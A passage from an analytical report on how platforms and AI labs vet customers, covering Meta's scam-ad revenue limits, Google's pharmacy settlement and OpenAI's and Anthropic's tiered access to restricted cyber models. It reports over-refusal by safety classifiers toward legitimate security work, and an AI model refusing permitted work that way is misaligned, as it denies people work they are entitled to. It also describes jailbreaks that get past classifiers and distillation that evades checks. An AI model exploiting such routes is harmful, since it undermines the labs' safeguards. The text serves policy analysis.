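Phone numbers have similar problems. Google limits how many accounts each number can create, and Google's *Verify your account* tells users who hit the limit to borrow a number from a friend or relative. This helps people whose numbers have a bad history, but the number may then not belong to the account holder. India has gone further with a rule that ties online accounts to an active SIM card. Commsrisk, a site that covers telecoms fraud, argues that this raises the cost of keeping a fake account because the criminal can't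 reuse or discard the card. If the rule adds a daily cost of m, the condition in the formula becomes (r − m)/b > C. The rule could also lock out honest travellers who swap SIM cards abroad.

If an account requires a physical security key, the customer must have the device to log in, so a thief can't get in with just a stolen password. Gurley and Allen's interviewees considered keys the safest form of extra login protection, but too expensive and awkward for the general public. A company can reasonably ask more of customers who want dangerous capabilities, as OpenAI does with its hardware-key rule. Honest customers have to pay for the key and may be locked out if they lose it.

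A physical security key makes an account harder to share with many strangers, but a willing seller can mail the key to the buyer. It also doesn't protect a leaked API key, because software uses API keys without anyone logging in. Okta recommends replacing permanent API keys with credentials that expire quickly, and Kirk recommends spending caps and limits on the internet addresses that can use a key. A spending cap limits the bill if a key is stolen, but a cap set too low could cut off the firm's own product on its busiest day.

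Okta also wants AI companies to require new customers to sign up with a passkey, a login credential stored on the customer's device. It says it has not seen passkeys used in any of the sign-up fraud it tracks. That is weak evidence, because fraudsters have little reason to use passkeys while most services accept something easier, and because Okta sells passkey support. Okta concedes that passkeys won't stop a determined person from creating an account by hand.

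Companies could raise the price of verification codes further by sharing information about banned customers. Anton Dek, one of the leaders of the Cambridge study, says that a single SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms, which lets sellers spread its cost. Suppose a $5 card yields 50 codes, so the seller must charge at least 10 cents per code to cover the cost of the card. If platforms shared banned numbers and the card became useless after five codes, the seller would have to charge at least $1 per code.

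Okta manually shared its findings about the abuse with Anthropic, Amazon and Google, and with Cloudflare, whose network hid where one of the services was hosted. Cloudflare put a warning in front of that service's site but declined to act against a second address.

Shared bans also spread mistakes. If five companies each wrongly flag 1% of honest customers, independently of one another, and each bans anyone flagged by any of the five, about 5% of honest customers lose access to all five. A shared flag should therefore lead to an identity check instead of an automatic ban. Flags on phone numbers should also expire, because phone companies reissue old numbers to other people.

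## Why platforms relaxed vetting to protect revenue

Good vetting costs a platform money because the fraudsters it removes are paying customers. Meta tells investors that its efforts against illicit advertising "adversely affect our revenue". Reuters obtained internal Meta documents covering about four years, which include estimates of that cost and the limits managers put on it. These documents make Meta the best-documented case of a platform weighing fraud against revenue. But Reuters chose which parts to publish, and Meta says the selection distorts its approach.

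### How much Meta earned from scams

According to a Reuters series republished by The Pulitzer Prizes, Meta's staff projected in late 2024 that 10.1% of the year's revenue would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the estimate was "overly-inclusive". He said Meta had made it to validate its planned spending on fighting fraud and had later found that the true number was lower.

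Stone gave no other figure. Three months later, in February 2026, Meta security policy manager Rima Amin told a London advertising conference that "real scams" might have been 3–4% of 2024 revenue, according to The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads* (2026). She said that Meta had deliberately counted broadly, so the 10.1% also included suspicious ads that were not conclusively fraudulent and ads from honest businesses that scammers seemed to have copied.

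On 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, 3–4% is $4.9 billion to $6.6 billion. A separate internal document estimated $7 billion a year from scam ads with clear signs of fraud, so $5 billion to $7 billion looks reasonable for scams alone. The rest of the 10.1% included ads for things like illegal gambling and banned medical products.

The lower figure also depends on how Meta defines a scam. David Agranovich, who directs Meta's work on disrupting threats, said in March 2026 that the 10% included ads that "didn't actually violate our scam policies", according to The Record's *Meta says it culled millions of scam ads*. Some of those ads were presumably honest. Others may have been scams that Meta's rules did not cover, like the fake job offers that police in Singapore reported.

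In October 2024 executives showed Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, a plan for an approach they called moderate. Meta would concentrate on countries where it feared regulators would act soon. After the meeting, executives settled on cutting the 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. If Amin is right, eliminating every real scam would have brought the figure down to between 6% and 7%, so these targets could be more ambitious than they look. But the executives' description of the approach as moderate suggests they did not plan to eliminate scams.

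Some of Meta's earlier leniency had causes other than protecting ad revenue. In 2022 it classed scam ads as a "low severity" problem, and staff noted a lack of investment in automated detection. Meta laid off everyone on the team that handled advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands. It was also investing so heavily in virtual reality and AI that it ordered safety staff to restrict their use of its computing resources. Stone said that Meta had since substantially increased the number of people working on scam ads.

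### The 0.15% limit

In the first half of 2025, Meta's team for vetting questionable advertisers could not take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion, according to a February 2025 document. The manager in charge wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails," and noted that the limit covered revenue lost from both scam ads and harmless ads blocked by mistake.

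Stone said that the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. This is possible, since a finance team that expects enforcement to cost 0.15% would put that number in its forecast, but the explanation is harder to reconcile with the manager's word "guardrails". Even a soft limit would probably make staff more cautious if they had to explain exceeding it.

The $135 million limit looks very tight next to the $3.5 billion Meta earned every six months from the scam ads that carried the most legal risk. It is less than 4% of that amount. Four fraudulent campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 had brought in a combined $67 million a month. If no other advertisers had replaced that income, losing it for two months would have used up almost all of the limit.

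But other advertisers do replace some of the lost revenue, because Meta sells its ads by auction. If Meta removes a scam ad that would have paid $10 and the next bidder pays $9, Meta loses only $1. At that rate, Meta could remove $1.35 billion of scam ads before reaching its $135 million limit. Its target of cutting the estimated share from 10.1% to 7.3% meant removing ads worth 2.8% of revenue, nearly 19 times the limit, so other advertisers would have had to replace much of that income. Reuters did not report how much Meta expected to recover.

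A limit of this kind also gives the most protection to fraudsters who bid high. A fraudster who never ships anything can outbid honest shops by a wide margin, so removing him uses up more of the allowance than removing one who barely wins his auctions. Meta could have limited only the revenue it lost by blocking honest advertisers, which would have protected them from false positives without counting lost scam income as a cost.

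### Meta's reversal in China

In the second half of 2024, a special team at Meta used stronger enforcement tools to cut banned ads from 19% to 9% of the company's advertising revenue from China. That revenue was $18.4 billion for the year, so a drop of ten percentage points is worth about $1.8 billion a year. According to a late 2024 document, the team was then "asked to pause" its work "as a result of Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck".

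Meta disbanded the team, shelved other measures that had worked in its own tests, and lifted its freeze on new Chinese agencies in order to "unlock" revenue. About half of the $240 million a year from newly verified agencies came from ads that broke Meta's rules. By mid-2025, banned ads were back to about 16% of Chinese revenue.

Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg did not order it disbanded. According to Stone, Zuckerberg told the teams working on scams to redouble their efforts everywhere, including in China, and Meta reimposed the freeze on agencies in late 2024 because of their misconduct. Stone also wrote on Threads that those teams had doubled their fraud-reduction target (Lazarus, 2025, *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*). Reuters could not establish exactly what Zuckerberg had done.

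Closing a temporary team is ordinary, but Stone's account does not explain why the share of banned ads nearly doubled within months if Meta was redoubling its efforts in China too. More fraudsters may have been trying to advertise, since staff noted a spike in violations in May 2025.

Banned ads from the newly verified agencies were worth about $120 million a year, or roughly 0.7% of Meta's Chinese revenue, but the share of that revenue from banned ads rose by seven percentage points. Unless those agencies grew very quickly, most of the rebound came from advertisers who already had access. Meta probably did more damage by easing enforcement against existing customers than by admitting new ones.

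In February 2025 Meta's managers dropped the goal of bringing Chinese ads up to the standard of the rest of the world and aimed instead to "maintain the % of global harm" from China. Stone said this was part of concentrating on the worst harms to users worldwide. That is a fair reason to neglect some markets, but a company looking for the worst harms would normally start with China, which supplied about a quarter of all scam and banned ads on Meta's platforms and only 11% of Meta's revenue.

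In May 2025, Meta staff who had found $28 million of banned ads in 800 accounts discussed what to do. One asked whether Meta would punish the large Chinese partners that controlled many of the accounts. A colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". Before closing even the small group of accounts that ran almost nothing but banned ads, safety staff wanted to check that colleagues responsible for ad growth would not object.

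Rob Leathern, a former Meta executive who had worked on advertiser verification, told Lazarus that Meta could measure each agency's violation rate and drop those above a threshold. With a fixed rule like this, Meta could drop an agency without consulting its growth staff.

### Delaying regulators

Reuters reported, in a story republished by Carrier Management, that Meta's policy on universal verification was "reactive only", meaning that Meta would resist regulation and accept universal verification only where lawmakers required it. Stone denied that Meta acts only when forced or that it has tried to stall or weaken rules.

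In November 2024, some staff proposed that Meta announce a goal of verifying every advertiser, which would let it "set our own definitions of verification" and negotiate from a better position. Meta planned the announcement for the first half of 2025, then postponed it and finally cancelled it. The documents give no reason except that the leadership changed its mind.

Money is a plausible reason, given what staff expected universal verification to cost. Managers also worried that if Meta verified everybody, fewer businesses might pay for Verified for Business, which costs as much as $349.99 a month and includes an identity check, a badge and better customer support.

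Meta had what it called a "playbook" for delaying verification rules, which began a year before an expected law. Meta would offer the government a voluntary verification scheme and ask for time to let it work. After six months, it would require verification from "new and risky" advertisers. If the government still insisted on verifying all advertisers, Meta would ask for an extension.

Each of these steps could be sensible on its own. Checking risky advertisers first is probably the best use of a limited budget, and large systems often need extra time. But Meta's staff believed they could verify all advertisers in any country in less than six weeks, so a year of voluntary measures and extensions was not technically necessary.

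In Hong Kong, Meta helped financial regulators draft a voluntary "anti-scam charter", which Google also signed. In July 2025, a Meta lobbyist wrote to colleagues that the regulators had relaxed rules that would have required verification of financial advertisers, and that the final wording contained no new commitments. Lobbyists have a reason to exaggerate their successes to colleagues. The regulators told Reuters that those involved in the charter had no power to impose verification. Google said it signed because the charter would help its customers.

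### Cleaning the Ad Library

Japanese officials searched Meta's Ad Library for scams as a simple test of how well the company was controlling them, so Meta ran the same searches and deleted the scams it found. Near the end of this effort, staff found fewer than 100 scam ads in a week and none on the last four days. A prominent Japanese legislator praised the decline. Japan did not make verification compulsory, but Reuters did not establish that the cleaner results were the reason.

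If the platform has 10,000 scam ads and 500 contain words that officials are likely to search for, deleting those 500 removes every scam ad from the results of those searches but only 5% of the total. Stone said that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platform. That is true of the 500, but someone who sees only the search results would not know that 9,500 scam ads remain.

Meta also made searches show only active ads by default, which hid scams it had already removed. It reran its fraud checks on any ad that appeared in a search. This catches some scams that the first check missed, but only among ads that somebody has looked for. Managers considered removing keyword search altogether but decided against it because they expected regulators to object.

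A keyword search stops being a useful measure of fraud once the company knows the keywords. A regulator could avoid this by sampling ads at random, or by changing its search terms every week. It could also place its own fake scam ads, as the Reuters reporter did, and count how many Meta stops.

### Fines and revenue

Meta expected regulators to fine it up to $1 billion over scam ads. In November 2024 its staff compared this with the $3.5 billion it earned every six months from scam ads that carried "higher legal risk", such as those impersonating a brand or public figure. They concluded that the revenue almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement.

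| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | The most Meta expected to pay in penalties over scam ads |
| $2 billion | Estimated cost of setting up universal verification |
| $7 billion a year | Revenue from scam ads with higher legal risk |
| $7.9 billion a year | The most Meta expected to lose by blocking unverified advertisers (4.8% of 2024 revenue) |
| $9.3 billion | The most that possible rules in Europe and Britain could cost, if they made Meta liable for its users' scam losses |

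On these numbers, Meta had little financial reason to voluntarily verify every advertiser and a strong reason to prevent new liability rules. It did recognize the danger, and in 2025 it gave scams the highest possible score in an internal ranking of its regulatory, legal, reputational and financial risks.

But comparing the fine with the revenue overstates what Meta gained from scams, because other advertisers would have bought some of the same space. If they replaced 90% of the money, Meta's gain from $7 billion a year of scam ads would be $700 million, and a $1 billion fine would exceed a year's gain. If they replaced half, the gain would be $3.5 billion a year, and the fine would be less than a third of that. Outsiders don't know the replacement rate, so they can't say how large a fine would need to be to outweigh the gain, but a regulator could ask Meta for the rate.

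### Google's pharmacy settlement in 2011

Google faced a similar choice more than ten years earlier. In August 2011 it agreed to forfeit $500 million for letting online Canadian pharmacies advertise prescription drugs to people in the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Forfeits $500 Million Generated by Online Ads & Prescription Drug Sales*. Shipping prescription drugs into the United States is usually illegal.

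The Justice Department found that Google had known since 2003 that shipping prescription drugs from Canada to American customers was generally illegal. Google blocked pharmacies in other foreign countries from advertising to Americans but continued to allow Canadian ones. It also knew that many of the Canadian pharmacies sold drugs after an online consultation, without a valid prescription from a doctor. From 2003 to 2009, its support staff helped some of these pharmacies place and improve their ads. In its agreement with the Justice Department, Google acknowledged that it had improperly assisted them and accepted responsibility.

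It is less certain how far up the company this knowledge went. Peter Neronha, the federal prosecutor who led the case, said documents and witnesses showed that Google co-founder Larry Page "knew what was going on", according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Fox News. The settlement did not single out Page or any other executive, and it meant the emails Neronha relied on would never come out at a trial. Google declined to discuss what Page knew.

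Federal agents had also tested Google's sales staff. They built fake websites, including one made to look as if a Mexican drug lord were selling steroids, and spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on ads. According to CJR, an informant named Whitaker said he told Google's ad executives about the illegal parts of the sites while a tape recorder ran. His word alone would be weak evidence because agents found him through a separate fraud investigation, but a recording is much stronger.

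Google tightened its vetting only after it learned of the investigation in 2009. It then required online pharmacies to be certified by the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy, which inspects pharmacies in person and does not certify Canadian ones. Google also hired an outside company to catch pharmacies that slipped through its screening. In a 2014 court settlement, it agreed to spend at least $50 million a year for five years on keeping ads from such pharmacies off its service. Google could probably have introduced certification earlier, much as Meta could have verified its Taiwanese advertisers before the threat of fines.

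The size of Google's penalty is the biggest difference from what Meta expected. The $500 million covered Google's revenue from the ads plus the pharmacies' revenue from American customers. Koustas and Fleder (2011) pointed out in *Google to pay $500 Million Regarding Pharmacy Advertising; What is Next?* that this was far more than Google had earned from the ads. They assumed that Google agreed because prosecutors had threatened criminal charges that would have hurt it even more.

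Let R be what the platform earns from illegal ads, V what the advertisers take from customers and q the chance that the government catches the platform. If other advertisers would not have filled the space, the ads are unprofitable for the platform when

q(R + V) > R, which rearranges to q > R/(R + V).

If advertisers take $4 for every $1 they spend on ads, the government needs to catch the platform only 20% of the time to deter it. A penalty limited to the platform's own revenue would deter it only if the government always caught it. Even if the government always did, a $1 billion fine on $7 billion of annual revenue would not deter the platform unless other advertisers replaced most of that revenue.

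### What changed in 2026

Meta moved towards wider verification in March 2026, a few months after the Reuters reports, by setting a target of 90% of revenue from verified advertisers. Asked why it did not aim for 100%, the company told The Record that verification works best as part of a "multi-layered, risk-based approach". Ten per cent of Meta's 2024 revenue is more than $16 billion, a large sum to come from small businesses like the ice cream shop in Meta's example. How well the target works will depend on how Meta decides which unverified advertisers are low-risk.

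In February, US senators Ruben Gallego and Bernie Moreno introduced the SCAM Act. It would require social media companies to take "reasonable steps" to verify advertisers, and would let the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general act against companies that did not. Congress had not passed it by October, when campaigners launched a petition for it on Resistbot's *Congress* page. Meta argues that checking only risky advertisers is enough, and the phrase "reasonable steps" could allow that.

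Campaigners want states to adopt a stricter measure, a model bill called the SAFE Platforms Act. Check My Ads, a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants platforms to verify each advertiser before any ads run, according to *Check My Ads Launches Campaign Pressing Platforms to Curb Online Scams* (2026). The group argues that scammers can otherwise move from one platform to another. An executive order that President Trump signed in March focused on law enforcement and victim compensation, and put no direct new obligations on platforms.

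There have been more lawsuits than laws. The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, followed by the Consumer Federation of America, a consumer group, in April 2026 and Santa Clara County in May. On 22 October Rhode Island became the first US state to bring such a case, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*. The state's attorney general, Peter Neronha, led the Google investigation.

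Rhode Island wants the court to impose penalties for each violation, return money to consumers, take Meta's profits from the ads and appoint a monitor. One ad cited in its complaint had over 2,000 versions and promised to reverse Alzheimer's within 45 days. The state also argues that a banned advertiser can return as soon as it provides a new email address or phone number. Meta disputes the Reuters reporting that the complaint draws on and has pointed to its progress against scams.

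One obstacle for these cases is Section 230, the US law that generally protects websites from liability for what other people publish on them. The Consumer Federation disputes that it protects Meta here, as MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026) reported in July. *Meta sued over crypto fraud* (Kitson, 2026) reports that three users who lost money to crypto scams took another approach in September, alleging that Meta actively helped to create, place and target the ads. If a court agreed, the ads would no longer be purely other people's content. The AI-written variants that Meta offered the Reuters reporter are the kind of evidence such a case would need.

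Meta has also had some success in court. In a case about ads that impersonated two financial professionals to promote an investment scheme, a federal judge in California called its arguments for dismissal "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*. Meta has also asked a court to dismiss a scam-ads suit, arguing that its terms of service never promised the "impossible task" of shielding users from all misleading content (MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026)). That is a fair description of what any platform can promise, but a weaker answer to the claim that Meta knew which advertisers were probably fraudsters and charged them more.

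The largest penalty Meta currently faces is in the European Union, where the preliminary findings of 3 December could lead to a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission. That maximum would be about $9.9 billion on 2024 revenue, compared with the $1 billion Meta had planned for. The actual fine would depend on how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and could be much smaller.

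The Commission found that the risk from scam ads had stayed largely the same through Meta's first four annual risk reports, even though Meta had identified it. The Commission's suggested remedies include advertiser verification, better training for reviewers, and sharing warnings with banks. Meta firmly rejected the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), which relays an Associated Press report.

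### What pushes the labs to loosen their checks

OpenAI and Anthropic also lose income when they turn customers away. By November 2025, OpenAI had committed to spending more than a trillion dollars on infrastructure, according to Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*. Those commitments make it expensive for OpenAI to lose customers over a slow or faulty identity check, but they don't show that it has loosened any check for money.

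Anthropic now has public shareholders, who may want faster growth but have almost no control over the company. According to Fortune's October 2026 account of Anthropic's filing to go public, a trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. A single share held through the co-founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

Founder control alone is not much of a safeguard, since Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta. Anthropic's trust is a more important difference, because its members do not directly profit when revenue grows. It is not publicly known whether the trust has ever influenced a decision about vetting customers. Anthropic's employees and founders, who run the checks, still benefit from a higher share price.

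Customer complaints also push the labs to loosen their checks. One developer who failed OpenAI's identity check wrote on OpenAI's forum that this was a reason to line up alternatives. Switching to another lab's model can be fairly easy, while a shop can reach Facebook's users only through Meta. A lab that is much stricter than its rivals could therefore lose honest customers faster than Meta would.

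Model providers have made some choices that favour convenience or revenue. OpenAI let developers with a long payment history use o3 without showing ID. AWS, which sells Claude through Bedrock, grants access as soon as a customer submits the form. These choices are much milder than Meta's decision to let some big spenders accumulate more than 500 strikes, because they affect identity checks rather than enforcement against repeat violators.

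### What pushes the labs to tighten them

Distillation gives the labs a reason to vet that Meta never had with scam ads. A company that trains its own model on Claude's answers can take customers from Anthropic, whereas a fraudster who advertises on Facebook takes money from Facebook's users.

Even a lab that cares only about profit should ban a customer when p > L/(L + H), where p is the probability that the customer is a distiller, L is the loss from banning an honest customer, and H is the net loss from keeping a distiller. Suppose an honest customer is worth $1 million to the lab, so L = $1 million. A distiller also pays $1 million but costs the lab $10 million in lost sales, so H = $9 million. The lab should then ban anyone with more than a 10% chance of being a distiller. Meta's threshold for banning suspected fraudsters, who pay Meta and harm others, was 95%.

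Labs also lose less than ad platforms when they remove abusers who don't pay full price. Resellers that rely on free credits use computing capacity that the lab could sell to someone else, whereas showing one more ad costs Meta very little.

The labs have acted accordingly. Anthropic barred companies majority-owned from unsupported regions in 2025, which cost it some sales. It has since tightened verification on the routes that fraudsters used most. The NSA, CISA and FBI issued an advisory on Chinese distillation in September, which showed that the US government has the same interest in this case.

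Unlike distillers, criminal hackers usually harm people with no connection to the lab, and they pay for their requests like anyone else. Apart from the risk of lawsuits, new rules and a damaged reputation, a lab that thinks only of profit is in much the same position as Meta when it deals with these customers. Checks designed to catch distillation may not help much against hackers, because those checks look for thousands of similar requests or a Chinese parent company, and a hacker may need only a few requests and have no such parent.

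The labs may not expect to bear the full cost of a disaster either. In a 2025 interview, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was asked how the company would insure against accidents from its infrastructure. He said that when something gets "sufficiently huge", the federal government is "kind of the insurer of last resort". He later said he had meant events that go catastrophically wrong, such as an AI coordinating a large cyberattack, and that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centres. He was probably right that governments act as insurers of last resort, but a company that expects this has less reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

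Reputation should push the labs toward stricter vetting, and Meta makes the same argument about itself. Agranovich told reporters that "scams are bad for business" because they undermine trust in Meta's advertising. He may well be right in the long run, but Meta's managers still limited what enforcement could cost over the next six months.

However, both labs withhold some of their most capable models from ordinary customers, which costs them sales and mostly protects other people. This is some evidence that they behave differently from Meta, whose documents describe universal verification as something to put off. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 are weaker evidence, because many of those accounts may never have paid anything.

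No internal document has come to light showing that a lab has a revenue limit like Meta's. This is only mildly reassuring, because Meta's limit became public through a leak. Each lab could show whether revenue affects its enforcement by publishing who can overturn a ban on a large customer and whether sales staff have a say before the lab closes an account.

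## How OpenAI and Anthropic decide who gets their restricted models

OpenAI and Anthropic sell their best models to the public with some abilities held back, mainly in hacking and biology. Customers who need those abilities have to apply for them. An ordinary customer may have to show ID, but these applicants must also explain what they do and how they protect their accounts. At the higher levels of access, the labs ask for evidence that someone else can confirm.

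### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026, and it is now the access programme for Daybreak, OpenAI's range of security products. The programme has two tiers, and one model needs a further approval.

Blue is for defensive work, such as analysing malicious software or checking that a patch works. Red also covers attacks that a system's owner has permitted. In a penetration test, for example, a company pays specialists to break into its own network and report how they did it. According to OpenAI, the levels differ as follows:

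| | Blue | Red | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Red organizations |
| What it adds | Fewer refusals on general models up to GPT-6 Sol | Fewer refusals on the newest general models, plus the security model GPT-5.6 Cyber | OpenAI's newest security model |
| Extra conditions | For individuals, a paid plan, a physical security key and an ID check | Separate approval and tighter access controls | A further approval, and requests only from listed internet addresses |

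OpenAI checks an individual's ID only after they have the paid plan and the key. Existing users had until 1 October 2026 to comply. OpenAI accepts only keys that can prove their model and hold a secret that can't be copied, so a passkey saved on a phone doesn't count. The same security settings turn off passwords and text-message codes. Applicants must be at least 18, and passing every check doesn't guarantee approval.

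An organization applies through an administrator. OpenAI may ask about its security expertise, its planned work and the account it will use. It also considers whether the applicant can strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", a judgement about usefulness on which two reviewers could easily disagree. Spending money doesn't guarantee admission.

OpenAI's Red tier unlocks far more than its Blue tier. OpenAI tested how often its models would help with requests such as bypassing a login or chaining several vulnerabilities into one attack. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which only Red customers can use, completed 95.0%. On this measure, a criminal who got into Blue by deceiving OpenAI would gain almost nothing, so it makes sense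 for OpenAI to check Blue applicants less thoroughly.

Blue access still carries risk. In another of OpenAI's tests, models had to turn a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack. Within the standard step limit, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did better than the specialist model. A model that refuses a blunt request may still be very capable when the task looks like research.

OpenAI has kept its newer models out of Blue. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed Astra's release in August because the model had shown critical hacking abilities in safety tests. Astra is now on sale, but Blue customers get it with the ordinary safeguards unless they work in an organization with Red approval.

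GPT-6 Cyber, launched on 5 November, has the tightest access. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI first released it to a small number of approved customers because of concerns about misuse. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), a software directory entry, repeats OpenAI's figure that the model turned 48.5% of the vulnerabilities in one test into working attacks, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. OpenAI doesn't state on its programme pages how many customers hold any level of access.

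### One Anthropic model sold in two versions

Anthropic sells its strongest model as two products. Claude Fable is generally available, and Claude Mythos is for vetted customers and has some of the safeguards removed.

Fable's safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that check the conversation for dangerous requests. When they detect one about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt at distillation, a weaker model answers instead and the user is told. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, that model was Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers cautious and said they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

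That average is a poor guide to how often the classifiers interrupt security professionals. If 2% of sessions were security work and the classifiers interrupted every one of them, the overall rate would still be well under 5%. Axios reported that many defenders had been running into high refusal rates across the leading models, and a verification programme is partly a remedy for this.

The split also means that an attacker who fails the vetting could still get Mythos's abilities through a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the classifiers. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any request, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic concedes that it probably can't prevent jailbreaks completely, so it aims to make them slow and expensive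 enough that it can catch the people using them.

In June, Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for both Fable and Mythos, so it had no financial reason to move customers from one to the other. (A token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word.) GPT-6 Cyber costs $20 and $100, according to TrustList, well above OpenAI's general models. The higher price could reflect higher costs, but it gives OpenAI a small financial reason to approve more customers.

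### Project Glasswing, from about 50 organizations to about 200

Anthropic made its first restricted release in April 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview to organizations it had picked itself for a program called Project Glasswing. Security teams had no public application form. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in free use.

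On 2 June Anthropic added 150 organizations to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to about 200. They included companies in power, water, healthcare and communications. NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* reports that the group spans more than 15 countries.

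Picking well-known organizations by hand is a strong identity check because nobody can plausibly pretend to be Apple. However, it works only for a small number of customers, and it does not vet the thousands of employees who might use a customer's account.

The case for expanding access further depends on what defenders can do with the results. Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities before the launch, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching them. Suppose defenders can fix 1,000 vulnerabilities a month and existing members already find 3,000. Another member that only searches for vulnerabilities would add to the backlog, while one that can fix its own software would add protection. Either would add the same risk of a leak, which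 favours admitting companies that maintain important software over companies that mainly look for flaws in other people's.

In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing members into the top tier of its new verification programme, although it says most critical infrastructure companies working on defence don't need that tier. Some members may therefore have kept more access than they would get if they applied today. Meta's agency partners also kept privileges because of who they were, though Glasswing members have no comparable record of abuse.

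### What Anthropic asks security teams and scientists to prove

Security teams now apply through the Cyber Verification Program, which covers the Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. It has three tiers, as described by Anthropic:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Penetration tests and writing attack tools | Permitted attacks on systems such as power grids and flight controls |
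| Who can apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations |
| Users allowed | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Main evidence | Identity or business verification and a description of the work | Proof of security work that others can confirm | Proof of authority to test such systems, reviewed with the US government |

An established testing firm can meet Anthropic's Red Team evidence requirements with a professional accreditation, full membership in an international forum of incident-response teams, or recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm without any of these must be at least a year old and have public information about its services, two testers with recognized certificates, and a recent contract, test report or client reference. Anthropic wants links to registries it can check, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

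Beijing Tengze, the large Meta advertiser whose listed address didn't exist, could have supplied a registration certificate much more easily than two certified testers and a satisfied client. A determined fraudster could still invent the client or hire the testers, but that costs far more than giving a false phone number.

However, most of this evidence measures competence. Public credit for finding a vulnerability shows that the applicant is skilled at it, but a criminal can be too. The most useful evidence is something the applicant would hate to lose, such as an accreditation, because a firm that loses its accreditation can also lose the clients who rely on it.

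Anthropic also relies on what applicants say about themselves. Red Team applicants must attest that they run background checks and use company-controlled devices, and in-house teams must confirm that somebody with authority approves each test in advance. Facebook ran into the risk of this with political ads, when it checked who was filling in the form but not what they wrote. Attestations are still useful, because a false one gives Anthropic a simple reason to remove a customer without proving an attack.

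Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program for biology. In June it planned to enrol a small number of researchers and give them Fable 5 with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed but the cyber safeguards in place. Approval under the cyber programme doesn't unlock biology either. Separating the two is sensible because a good reason to design proteins isn't a reason to write hacking tools, and because it limits what someone can do with a stolen account.

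### Client work

By default, an Anthropic customer with special access can use it only on its own systems. A security firm that wants to use it for clients needs separate approval for each service. Its staff must operate Claude themselves and give the client finished work, so the client never sends a request to the model. Anthropic also accepts applications for tightly limited defensive products, but not yet for products that let customers prompt the model freely.

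OpenAI has a similar arrangement with partners such as IBM, Accenture and CrowdStrike. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), approved partners cannot pass their access on to their customers. Ordinary Daybreak customers may not resell access or build it into a product. Amazon Bedrock customers still need OpenAI's approval for Daybreak.

These rules deal with the weakness that hidden resellers exploit, because the lab has vetted the organization that writes the requests. Like Meta's rules, they depend on partners obeying them, but a partner like IBM has more to lose by breaking them than one of Meta's small second-tier agencies.

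### After admission

Admitted customers still face limits. Daybreak is off until an administrator turns it on for particular projects or people, and some requests fail even then. Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and anything meant to cause physical damage.

Both labs monitor use. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the company keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. OpenAI lists monitoring among its controls, along with identity checks and legal attestations.

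Unlike an ad platform, a lab can watch the harmful work itself. It sees the code the customer wants to attack and each step the model takes, so it may be able to intervene before anyone is hurt.

The lab still can't tell from a request whether the customer has permission to test the target. Vetting makes this harder in one respect, because attack requests that would look alarming from a shop are routine from a security testing firm. The lab therefore needs to look for requests that don't match the work the customer declared. If a firm that said it tests banks starts probing an airport, the lab should call the firm, although it may just have a new client.

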